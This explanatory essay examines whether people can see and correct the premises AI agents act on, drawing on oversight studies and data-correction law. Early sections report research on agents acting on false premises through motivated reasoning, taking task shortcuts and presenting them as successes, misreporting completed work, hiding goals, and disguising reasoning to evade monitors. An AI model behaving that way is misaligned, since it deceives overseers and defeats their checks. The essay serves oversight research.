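While working on the task, Mythos 5 often continued to reason that the maintainer was simulated, so the results don't quite show that these models knew the truth and ignored it. Mythos 5 may have acted on one premise and stated another when questioned separately. This mismatch would still be a serious problem for anyone who checks an agent by asking it, because they would hear the correct premise and see no reason to intervene.

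The model's arguments for the false premise were also poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of notes for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, correcting one premise may only lead the model to another that permits the same action.

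These simulations covered one unusual kind of task, in which a model had long been trying to solve a difficult problem. The one model that never attacked, Claude Opus 5.5, also wrote more often that it might be in a test of its behaviour, so it might act differently elsewhere. Still, a milder form of the problem appears in office tasks. Most of the older agents that Zhao and colleagues tested could report that a search had counted a second reservation, but many cancelled the first one anyway.

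### When self-reports are informative

It is harder for a model to hide a premise that it has to write down to do the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it, but if a harmful plan takes several steps of calculation, the model usually has to write them out in its reasoning, where a monitor can read them. The models they tested could learn to disguise such reasoning, but only with considerable help.

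This is reassuring for complicated premises, such as a chain of estimates behind a budget. It helps Maria less, because a model can assume that two people called Maria Lopez are the same person without writing out any reasoning. It can easily act on this kind of premise without stating it.

Agents also disclose much that reflects badly on them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs where they took one. In 59% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. But most of those agents did not admit to a fault. In 43% of all the runs, the agent described the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy.

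That may be enough to let people correct the agent. A person who reads "I matched the applicant to the court record by name" can see the mistake even if the agent presents the match as sound. In the other 41% of runs, though, the agent's prose included nothing that specific to warn the reader.

Some evidence also suggests that models have access to their own priorities. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller model to make choices, such as between flats or loans, using randomly chosen weights for each attribute. The training didn't include the weights themselves, but when asked, the models described them fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have done this by repeating what people usually say about flats. Further training on accurate descriptions improved their reports, including reports about choices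 they hadn't been specially trained to make.

### Training models to report honestly

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, which it calls confessions. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the model should have followed, states whether it followed them, and mentions any doubts. During training, a grader rewards the report only for honesty. The report doesn't affect the score for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated on the task.

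This avoids the mistake in Google's training run, where the model could improve its score by keeping quiet. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model trained to confess broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Those cases include responses with nothing to confess, so the share of violations it failed to confess was higher.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025), by Chloe Li and colleagues, found that honesty about small matters can carry over to larger ones. The researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes in their answers to simple questions, then gave them hidden goals and asked about those goals. The trained models almost always admitted the goals, while models without the training lied.

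Both methods are better suited to misconduct than to false premises. OpenAI's researchers found that when the model failed to confess, it had often misunderstood the situation and didn't recognize that it had done anything wrong. Similarly, a letting agency's system that mistakenly treats the eviction record as Maria's has no misconduct to confess. A useful report would have to include premises the model treats as certain, such as "I assumed that the Maria Lopez in the court record is the applicant". A developer could ask for a list of these premises and reward its completeness, but checking the list would require changing each premise and rerunning the decision.

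A model may also misreport its work without planning to mislead. According to *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, the reasoning before a false account of completed work often contains nothing more suspicious than a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done". Models that cheated more on tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, which may mean they are generally careless about truth. If so, a reader couldn't identify the false accounts by looking for signs of deceit in the reasoning.

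### What a displayed premise shows

How much Maria can conclude from a premise on her screen depends on how it got there. If the agency's software displays the court record it gave the model, she knows that the model had the record, but not that the record made any difference. If the model gives the record as its reason, the record is a sensible thing to check first, particularly if nothing else in her file counts strongly against her. She can't assume that a premise missing from the model's list played no part, since models in the hint experiments usually didn't mention the hint that had changed their answer.

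A designer can sometimes make a premise affect what an agent does without relying on the model's account, as the street check did in the retail test. The letting agency could have its software discard any court record with the wrong date of birth before the model sees the file. This works only for premises the designer thought of in advance.

For the rest, the agency can make the correction, run the application again several times and tell Maria the result. This takes little effort when the decision is made from a written file. If an agent deletes folders or cancels bookings, the developer can rerun the choice without carrying it out.

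## Do people catch errors when the premises are shown?

Suppose the letting agency reruns Maria's application, finds that the eviction record changed the outcome, and shows her the record. She will almost certainly notice that it belongs to someone else, because she knows where she has lived. But an agent's user often sees premises that aren't about their own life, such as a price the agent estimated or a website it relied on. In experiments, people have failed to notice many wrong premises of this kind.

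### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work using its plan, a log of its steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Only two people noticed, one because the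 agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Participants also took longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

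The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full log. Readers could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the text and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They used the new interface for four and the ordinary log for the other four.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
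|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when the person accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface because people using the ordinary log mistakenly rejected two correct answers.

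People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface. This could make the error harder to correct later, because confident people may be less likely to look again. With only 12 participants, all these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for accuracy includes both a large improvement and a moderate decline. The interval for the increase in confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero.

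### Why the agent's assumptions were hard to judge

Some of the agent's assumptions had no single right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people change their minds about what they wanted after seeing some results.

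In the third study, participants had to imagine they had asked the questions. Several said the list of assumptions would be more useful in everyday life. This makes sense, because a participant judging an invented request can only guess whether the family lives in Washington, which a real parent would know.

The agent also made many small choices that nobody could have predicted when approving its plan. For example, it assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum were state residents but that visitors to the aquarium were not. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. Asking the user about every such choice would be a burden, so the agent makes most of them itself.

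People in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page. The displays also did little to help people spot what the agent had left out. One participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

The new interface could repeat the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but followed the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect these ticks contributed to people's overconfidence. A commercial version could have the same fault if a model wrote the list from the agent's log.

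### Labelled premises and hidden defects

In a larger experiment, people also liked a clearer display but judged answers no better with it. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked 80 people to check a model's solutions to mathematical word problems. Half the solutions were wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step solutions. The other group read solutions divided into separate steps with labelled premises and results, and could click to see which earlier steps each step depended on.

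People rated the labelled version easier to use and more useful. But they correctly judged 62% of the solutions, against 68% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The labelled solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the labels.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

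In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but often their extra checks could not reveal the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Testing it with a cancelled charge did not expose this, but testing it with a charge and then an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but they misread it in five of those.

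A list of premises can at least show people what to check. For *Assumption Harvesting*, Frank Cheng interviewed eight students and early-career professionals in Taipei before a workshop on using language models. None described systematically looking for the assumptions behind an answer. But when the model listed its assumptions, they could often recognise which were doubtful or likely to change its recommendation. The pilot was tiny and didn't measure how often they were right.

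### People reading their own files

The evidence looks more encouraging when people check their own records. In a study for Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review 2,968 of their own credit reports, roughly one per person from each of the three large credit bureaus. It announced the results in February 2013. The sample matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped each person look for errors and encouraged them to dispute any that could affect their credit.

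According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 262 of the 1,001 participants (26%) reported at least one potentially material error, and a bureau changed the files of 206 (21%). Credit scores changed for 129 people (13%), and for 52 (5%) the change was enough to put them in a less risky category of borrower, which could get them a cheaper loan.

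About four in five people who reported a material error got a change to their file. That suggests most of them had found a real problem, but a credit bureau must also delete entries it can't verify, so a change doesn't prove the entry was false. The other 56 people got no change, and the FTC later followed up on unresolved disputes.

A newer check by volunteers found errors more often. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* drew more than 4,000 participants, and 44% of those who managed to check their credit reports said they found at least one error. The higher rate doesn't mean that reports have become less accurate, because the survey relied on participants' own accounts and counted mistakes in personal information as well as in debts.

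Medical records provide evidence on a larger scale. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed 22,889 American patients who had read the notes from their medical visits. About 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. One patient, a pianist, saw the doctor about hand pain, but the note recorded none. Another said that a transplant centre had mixed up their records with those of a patient with the same name, which is the mistake Maria faces.

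Bell and colleagues didn't check these reports against other evidence, and some may reflect disagreements between patient and doctor. Experience, education or motivation may also affect whether people catch errors. Of the patients who had read four or more notes, 27% reported a mistake, compared with 10% of those who had read only one, though the first group also had more notes that could contain mistakes.

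### Why personal facts may be easier to check

People checking their own files can often compare a claim with what they already know. Maria knows where she has lived, and the pianist knew why they had gone to the doctor. But to check an agent's estimate of a ticket price, a user has to look up the price, which repeats some of the work they delegated. People also have something to lose if they miss a mistake in their own files.

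This advantage has limits. Maria doesn't know whether a court ordered the other Maria Lopez's eviction, and few people could say whether a bureau has calculated their credit score correctly. An agent's user also sometimes has the same advantage. If the agent wrongly assumes that the user lives outside Washington, the user could correct it at a glance, because where they live is a personal fact too.

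The studies can't show how much better people are at checking facts about themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, so they could count the errors that people missed. The FTC figure of 26% is the share of people who reported an error, and nobody knows how many errors people overlooked. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients identified errors in their records, but the researchers also had no information on the actual error rate.

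The people checking credit reports also had a trained helper, while those checking the agent worked alone on somebody else's questions. People have little reason to dispute an error that improves their credit score, so the credit report study probably missed many errors of that kind. A fairer test would give the same people an assistant with known errors, some in its information about them and some in its own working, and allow equal time and help for each kind.

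### Choosing which premises to show

Even easy checks add up. Suppose an agent relies on 20 premises, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one premise is wrong is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

A one-in-three chance of an error seems worth guarding against, but few people will carefully check 20 items before an agent books a table. If they check only five, there is about a 10% chance that those five include an error. One participant in the third agent study predicted that in daily life they would check only some of the requirements.

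A long list of correct premises may also make people less careful. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the agent had made an obvious mistake, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. This is weak evidence because the 11 cases came from six people, but it suggests that a reader who has confirmed 19 correct premises may not notice that the 20th is wrong.

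A designer therefore has to choose which premises to show. One way is to estimate what showing each premise is worth:

value = p × n × L − c

Here p is the chance that the premise is wrong, n is the chance that the reader notices the error if there is one, L is the loss they would avoid by correcting it, and c is the effort of reading the premise. If the result is positive, the premise is worth showing.

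Suppose a wrongful rejection would cost Maria $3,000, and correcting the eviction record would reduce her chance of rejection by 80 percentage points. The avoidable loss is then $2,400. The agency's system also assumes that she has rented her present flat for 26 months, but correcting that number would hardly affect the decision. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| | The eviction record is hers | She has rented her flat for 26 months |
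|---|---|---|
| Chance it is wrong (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Chance she notices (n) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $2,400 | $3 |
| Cost of reading (c) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Value of showing it | $42.70 | −$0.23 |

The agency should show her the eviction record. The length of her tenancy isn't worth showing, even though it is five times as likely to be wrong.

The formula has to use Maria's loss, because the agency loses little by wrongly rejecting her. The agency should still check whatever it can before leaving her to check the rest.

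The formula also treats each premise separately, although every extra line takes some of the reader's attention away from the others. If adding 19 minor premises reduced Maria's chance of noticing the eviction record from 90% to 30%, the value of showing the record would fall from $42.70 to $13.90. The designer should subtract that loss from the value of the extra lines. The formula leaves out false alarms too, such as the two correct answers that participants rejected in the agent study.

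### The value of asking a question

The same reasoning can help an agent decide when to interrupt its user. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from decision theory that compares the expected result of acting now with that of acting after the user answers a question.

Let θ stand for what the user wants, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for how good action a would be in that case. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

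V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

For a possible question q, the agent estimates the probability of each answer y and how that answer would change its beliefs, giving new beliefs b_y. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, provided that the result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose a user has two flights and asks the agent to cancel one. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the user means the morning flight. If cancelling the right flight is worth 10 points and cancelling the wrong one is worth nothing, cancelling the morning flight now has an expected value of 8. A clear answer from the user would raise this to 10, so the agent should ask which flight they mean if the question inconveniences the user by less than 2 points. If the agent were 99% sure, asking would add only 0.1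 points. Asking "Why are you cancelling?" would add nothing if the agent would cancel the same flight whatever the answer.

The rule for showing a premise is a simple case of this. Showing a premise amounts to asking "Is this right?", and the answer is valuable only if the premise is wrong, the person says so, and the agent then does something better. Unlike the look-or-ask standard, the method also accounts for how unlikely a mistake is.

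Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping with vague requests. They compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, asked until they felt confident enough, or never asked. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the main alternatives for each condition. In one comparison, each question carried the same penalty, but a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. The agent kept asking questions for longer when making the diagnosis.

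The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a test with Gemini that combined animal guessing and diagnosis, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and with 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored zero. The method was asking questions that lost more points than they gained. Poor probability estimates may be part of the reason, since the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diagnosis than for animals.

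The agents also chose from questions and actions that the researchers had supplied. In real use, an agent would have to think of the right question first.

The method requires a penalty for each question, and Dong and colleagues used the same penalty for every question, leaving more realistic estimates to future research with users. The tenth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first. Several participants in the first agent study welcomed clarifying questions, and two wanted the agent to ask all its questions at once.

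## Which premises count as facts that a person can correct?

When an agent asks which of two flights to cancel, the user's answer settles the question. The eviction record in Maria Lopez's file is almost as easy to correct, because her birth certificate can show that the record belongs to someone else. But the letting agency's system may also have labelled her unreliable or given her a risk score of 82. It is less obvious what would make these claims wrong, or who could prove it. Laws on correction have to separate such claims from plain facts, and they do so in different ways.

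### From a birth date to a prediction

Suppose Maria's file contains these six claims:

| Claim | What would make it wrong | Who could show it |
|---|---|---|
| She was born on 3 May 1988 | Her birth certificate has another date | Maria |
| The eviction case is hers | The tenant in the case was someone else | Maria or the court |
| She has a low income (inferred from her postcode) | She earns more than the system counts as low | Maria, if she knows the threshold |
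| She is unreliable | It depends on what the label means | Possibly nobody |
| Her risk score is 82 out of 100 | The system used false data or miscalculated | Maria for the data, the agency for the calculation |
| She has a 20% chance of missing rent | The true rate among similar tenants is much higher or lower | Someone with records of many tenancies |

A person can refute an inferred claim about her income with a payslip as easily as she could refute a typing error. A guess about a fact is still true or false, so a claim should not be exempt from correction just because a system inferred it.

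It is harder to tell whether "unreliable" is a fact that Maria can correct. If the agency defines it as paying late twice in a year, she can use her receipts to show that the label is wrong. Without a definition, two people could agree about every payment she has made and still disagree about whether she is unreliable.

Maria can't refute the 20% prediction by paying her rent, because it implies an 80% chance that she will pay. Testing a figure like this takes many tenancies. If the system gives 100 unrelated tenants a 20% chance of missing rent and the figure is right, about 20 of them will miss it, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. If only five do, the figure is almost certainly too high.

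A prediction that is accurate across a group can still be a poor guide to one person in it. Suppose an agency predicts a 20% chance of missing rent for each of 1,000 applicants, and 200 of them do miss it. Of the 600 who have two years of receipts for rent paid on time, 24 miss it (4%), compared with 176 of the other 400 (44%). The 20% is right for an applicant if the agency knows nothing more, but 4% is right once it knows the applicant has receipts. Maria has no error to correct, but she has a good reason to ask the agency to add her receipts and calculate again.

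### Analyses and opinions in the EU Court of Justice

The European right to rectification covers inaccurate personal data, so the Court of Justice has had to decide what counts as personal data and what makes it inaccurate.

In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal document in which an official had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about them were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that an applicant could check the facts and have them corrected, but could not check the accuracy of a legal analysis in the same way. On this approach, Maria could correct the claim that she has an eviction, but not the agency's reasoning that an eviction justifies a refusal.

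The Court took a broader view of personal data in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments about a person. But that did not let him correct his wrong answers. An exam script is meant to record what a candidate knew on the day, so a script with wrong answers can still be accurate. It would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed it up with another candidate's or lost some of its pages. The comments would be inaccurate if they did not record what the examiner thought.

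This last point could make it harder for people to correct an AI system's assessment of them. If a company treats its system like the examiner, the label "unreliable" is accurate whenever the system produced it. Maria could then have the label corrected only if someone had copied it wrongly. A court could instead decide that, because the agency keeps the label to describe Maria, the label is accurate only if it describes her correctly. *Nowak* doesn't settle which test applies.

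In *Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union again judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. The Court's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) describes an Iranian who obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 by relying on their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that their gender identity was male, but the asylum authority registered them as female. When they later asked for a correction, the authority refused because they had not proved that they had undergone surgery. Agence Europe's *Rectification of gender identity data cannot be made conditional on proof* reports that Hungarian law had no procedure for recognising a transgender person's identity.

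The Court held that if the register's purpose was to identify the person, the entry should reflect the gender they lived in, rather than the one assigned at birth. The authority could reasonably ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but could never require proof of surgery. The ruling therefore limits both what an organisation can treat as accurate and what it can demand before correcting an entry. Szabó (2026), who advised the lawyer for the person concerned in a Hungarian case, argues that Hungarian courts have been slow to accept this and still treat gender identity only as a matter of self-determination, overlooking accuracy.

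Judging accuracy by purpose helps with many entries in an AI system's files. "A landlord filed an eviction case against Maria Lopez" is accurate in a court's index, where it is meant to help people find the case, but inaccurate in the applicant's file, where it is meant to describe her. However, the organisation usually decides the purpose, and may choose one that makes its data hard to fault.

### The right to reasonable inferences

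In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and ethics at Oxford, argue that rectification gives people too little protection against inferences. They say the Court's decisions let people control the data they hand over but give them little control over what companies conclude from it, although the conclusions often do more harm. People also find it hard to refute a prediction about what they will do.

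They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

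The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable without proving it false. Suppose a lender infers from an applicant's Facebook friends that the applicant will default. The applicant can't prove that they will repay, but they can argue that a lender shouldn't judge people by their friends, or that the method doesn't work. The lender would have to defend both its use of information about friends and the reliability of its method.

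One objection to a new right is that existing law already covers much of this. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions as well as facts. If they are right, regulators could already act against badly founded inferences. But the Court has not interpreted the principle that broadly, and a person who relies on their reading today may have to litigate for years.

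Companies can also object that a justification would reveal trade secrets. This objection has weakened since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, which lets a court or regulator weigh such claims. Another worry is that companies would write their own justifications, and regulators might read few of them.

A larger problem for someone in Maria's position is that a reasonable inference can be false. Inferring a low income from her postcode may be statistically sound but wrong about her. The inference would pass the reliability test, although a regulator might reject it as an unfair basis for refusing her a home. The right would therefore have to supplement ordinary correction, and it works best for claims like the 20% prediction, which no individual can disprove.

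### Colorado's line

The new act that the Colorado General Assembly passed does not let people correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The original bill had the same exclusion, so it was not a late concession.

The exclusion doesn't list inferences. The original bill used the word elsewhere, in the phrase "prediction, or other inference", so the drafters may have left it out of the exclusion deliberately. Maria could argue that her inferred income is "factually incorrect" data, which the act lets her correct. The agency could reply that the inference is an opinion or a prediction, and the text doesn't clearly rule that out.

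The Colorado attorney general's first draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would let people see much more information than they could correct. A company that rejects someone partly because of an inference would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. The draft gives the example of a job applicant rejected because a system inferred their socioeconomic status from their employment history and location. If the reason is a score, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it, as in "82 out of 100 based on prior rental history and credit score".

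This would help Maria even though she can't correct the 82. If her rental history contains the other woman's eviction, she can correct that and ask for reconsideration, which the draft defines as repeating the decision with the right data. Under the draft, Maria's word is enough to prove the error if the company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it.

The Colorado Department of Law also considers a file that is misleading even though its entries are genuine. In its example, a property manager refuses to renew a lease partly because of recorded violations of the rental agreement, but the file omits that investigators cleared the tenant of some of them. Rerunning the system without that information wouldn't help, so a human reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In a second example, all the data is correct, but the tenant has always paid on time and has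 no violations. This suggests that the system has malfunctioned, so the reviewer must examine it.

These details may have changed in the October revision, and Crenshaw complained that several of its provisions still went beyond the act.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A recent lawsuit raises the question of whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives people rights over a score that an AI system has produced. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who both have backgrounds in science and technology, applied for jobs in 2025 through software made by Eightfold AI. Neither got an interview, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*. They filed a class action, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, in a California state court on 20 January 2026.

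They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from sources including social media and sells employers a ranking of candidates. Its customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The software uses a large language model, as Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) explains, and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 5 for their likelihood of success. It also applies labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before a person reads the application, according to the complaint as summarised in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

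The plaintiffs argue that the score and the profile behind it are a consumer report, and that Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency. If so, it should have followed the act's rules on disclosure, consent and disputes. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* lists these among the duties that Eightfold allegedly ignored. The plaintiffs also rely on a similar California law and on the state's unfair competition law.

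The wording of the Fair Credit Reporting Act supports a reasonable argument that it covers scores given to applicants. A consumer report can include information about someone's character or personal characteristics, and the act covers companies that evaluate such information as well as those that assemble it. Scoring an applicant looks like evaluation. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that applied the act to algorithmic scores for workers, but withdrew it in 2025.

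Eightfold denies taking data from social media. A spokesperson said its platform works with data that candidates choose to share or employers provide. If that is true, Eightfold can argue that it sells a tool for sorting the applications an employer receives, rather than reports about people. The plaintiffs could answer that the employer didn't have the score until Eightfold produced it.

An earlier case, *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015), favours the defence. Job applicants objected to a feature that helped employers find people who might have worked with a candidate. Mintz's *California District Court Holds LinkedIn's Reference Searches* (2015) reports that a federal magistrate judge ruled that the results were not consumer reports, partly because the information came from LinkedIn's own members, who had supplied it in order to share it. But the feature listed possible references without rating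 anyone, whereas Eightfold's score is meant to show employers how suitable a candidate is.

Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California on 2 March 2026. It had until 20 April to ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the first case management conference was set for 4 June, according to a timeline by AI CERTs. Whether the FCRA covers AI scores was apparently still undecided on 1 October, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the lawsuit as a test of that question. Because the case is now in federal court, the plaintiffs must also show concrete harm, as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* requires. They can point out that employers received their scores, unlike the alerts that stayed in TransUnion's files.

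### What applicants could correct if the plaintiffs won

A victory would help applicants most in correcting ordinary facts. If Eightfold's profile gave the wrong degree or left out three years of work, an applicant could dispute the error, and the company would have to investigate.

A label such as "introvert" would be harder to dispute, because a court might decide that a personality label isn't the kind of information that can be inaccurate. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York held that an inaccuracy under the act must be objectively and readily verifiable. That decision was about a student loan and doesn't bind the court in California, but Eightfold could cite it. An applicant could still argue for deletion without proving that they are outgoing, because an agency must delete what it can't verify, and it's hard to see how anyone could verify that a stranger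 is an introvert.

Applicants probably couldn't correct the score. An agency can leave risk scores out of the file it shows applicants, though they might see the score in the employer's copy of the report. Someone who learns that they scored 2 out of 5 still doesn't know whether the score reflects a false job history or a low rating of their real one.

Correcting the job history also wouldn't necessarily change the outcome. The FCRA doesn't require the employer to reconsider, or the agency to calculate a new score, for a job the applicant has already lost. Colorado's draft would require a new decision, which makes its right more useful in this respect, even though the act expressly excludes scores. A victory in *Kistler* would mainly help applicants learn about the profile while the employer can still change its mind.

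### An assistant that stores "has a fear of failure"

Dash and colleagues examined ChatGPT memories, including a note that a user feared failure in major career decisions. Suppose an assistant shortens this to "User has a fear of failure", and the user reads it and thinks it is wrong. No document can settle whether it is, and psychologists could reasonably disagree about what would count as evidence.

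It helps to find out what the user originally wrote. If they typed "I'm terrified I'll fail this interview", they expressed a fear about one event, and the assistant turned it into a lasting trait. The user may be unable to disprove the trait, but can easily show that they never claimed to have it. A more accurate entry would be "Before an interview in March, the user said they were afraid of failing", which would remain true even if the user is generally very confident.

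The user could also have written "I have a fear of failure" and later changed their mind. The old statement is then an accurate record of what they said, much like Nowak's exam answers. But an assistant keeps the note to give suitable advice now, not to test what the user believed at the time. By the reasoning in *Deldits*, the note should be judged by that purpose, which an outdated description serves badly.

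The assistant should accept the user's correction even though people can be wrong about their own character. A friend might say that this user turns down every promotion and is obviously afraid of failing. But the assistant works for the user, nobody else needs the note, and deleting it by mistake would do little harm beyond making some career advice less personal. The user can still bring up the pattern if they want to discuss it.

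The answer would be different if the assistant's maker passed the note to an employer. The user would then have a reason to remove an unflattering claim even if it was true, so their word alone would be weaker evidence. But the employer would also have much less justification for holding a guess about the user's fears, and the user would have a good case for deleting it even if it was accurate.

### Correction, a note of disagreement or deletion

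Correction is the right remedy when evidence can establish the correct value for an entry, as with Maria's birth date. For a score, this means correcting the data and recalculating. Changing a doubtful score from 82 to 40 just because Maria objects would be making up a number.

A note of disagreement is useful when other people need to know what someone thought at the time. Deleting a diagnosis that the patient disputes, for example, could leave a later doctor unable to understand why the patient received a certain drug. US health privacy rules therefore let a provider refuse to change a record it considers accurate, but the patient can add a statement of disagreement, which the provider must include when it later discloses the disputed information. The record should also make clear whose opinion it is, because "Dr Shah suspected depression" is easier to assess than "Patient is depressed".

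A note would do little for Maria, because an agency that rejects everyone labelled unreliable may never read it, and an AI system may give it no weight. If the label relies on another woman's eviction, a note would leave that false premise in place, so the agency should remove the eviction and reconsider the label.

Deletion suits claims that nobody can verify and nobody needs, such as "introvert" in a hiring profile. It also means people don't have to reveal more about themselves to disprove a guess. A worker whom a system has wrongly labelled as pregnant shouldn't have to supply medical evidence to get the label removed. But people may also delete true information that others have good reason to use, such as a landlord's record of unpaid rent, so a right to delete should depend partly on whether the organisation has better evidence for the claim than its own inference.

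## Does a correction reach every place that relies on the error?

Suppose a letting agency deletes another woman's eviction, recorded by mistake, from Maria Lopez's file. By then its system may have saved the note "high risk" because of the eviction, and the agency may have let the flat to someone else. Correcting an error can therefore involve three tasks: fixing the stored claim, withdrawing what the system concluded from it, and undoing what anyone did because of it.

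Correcting an assistant involves the same work on a smaller scale. If a user deletes the false note "User is vegetarian", the assistant may still have a list of favourite restaurants that it chose because of the note, and a table booked at one of them on Friday. Copies of the note may also survive, since assistants such as ChatGPT store information in several places.

### Truth maintenance systems

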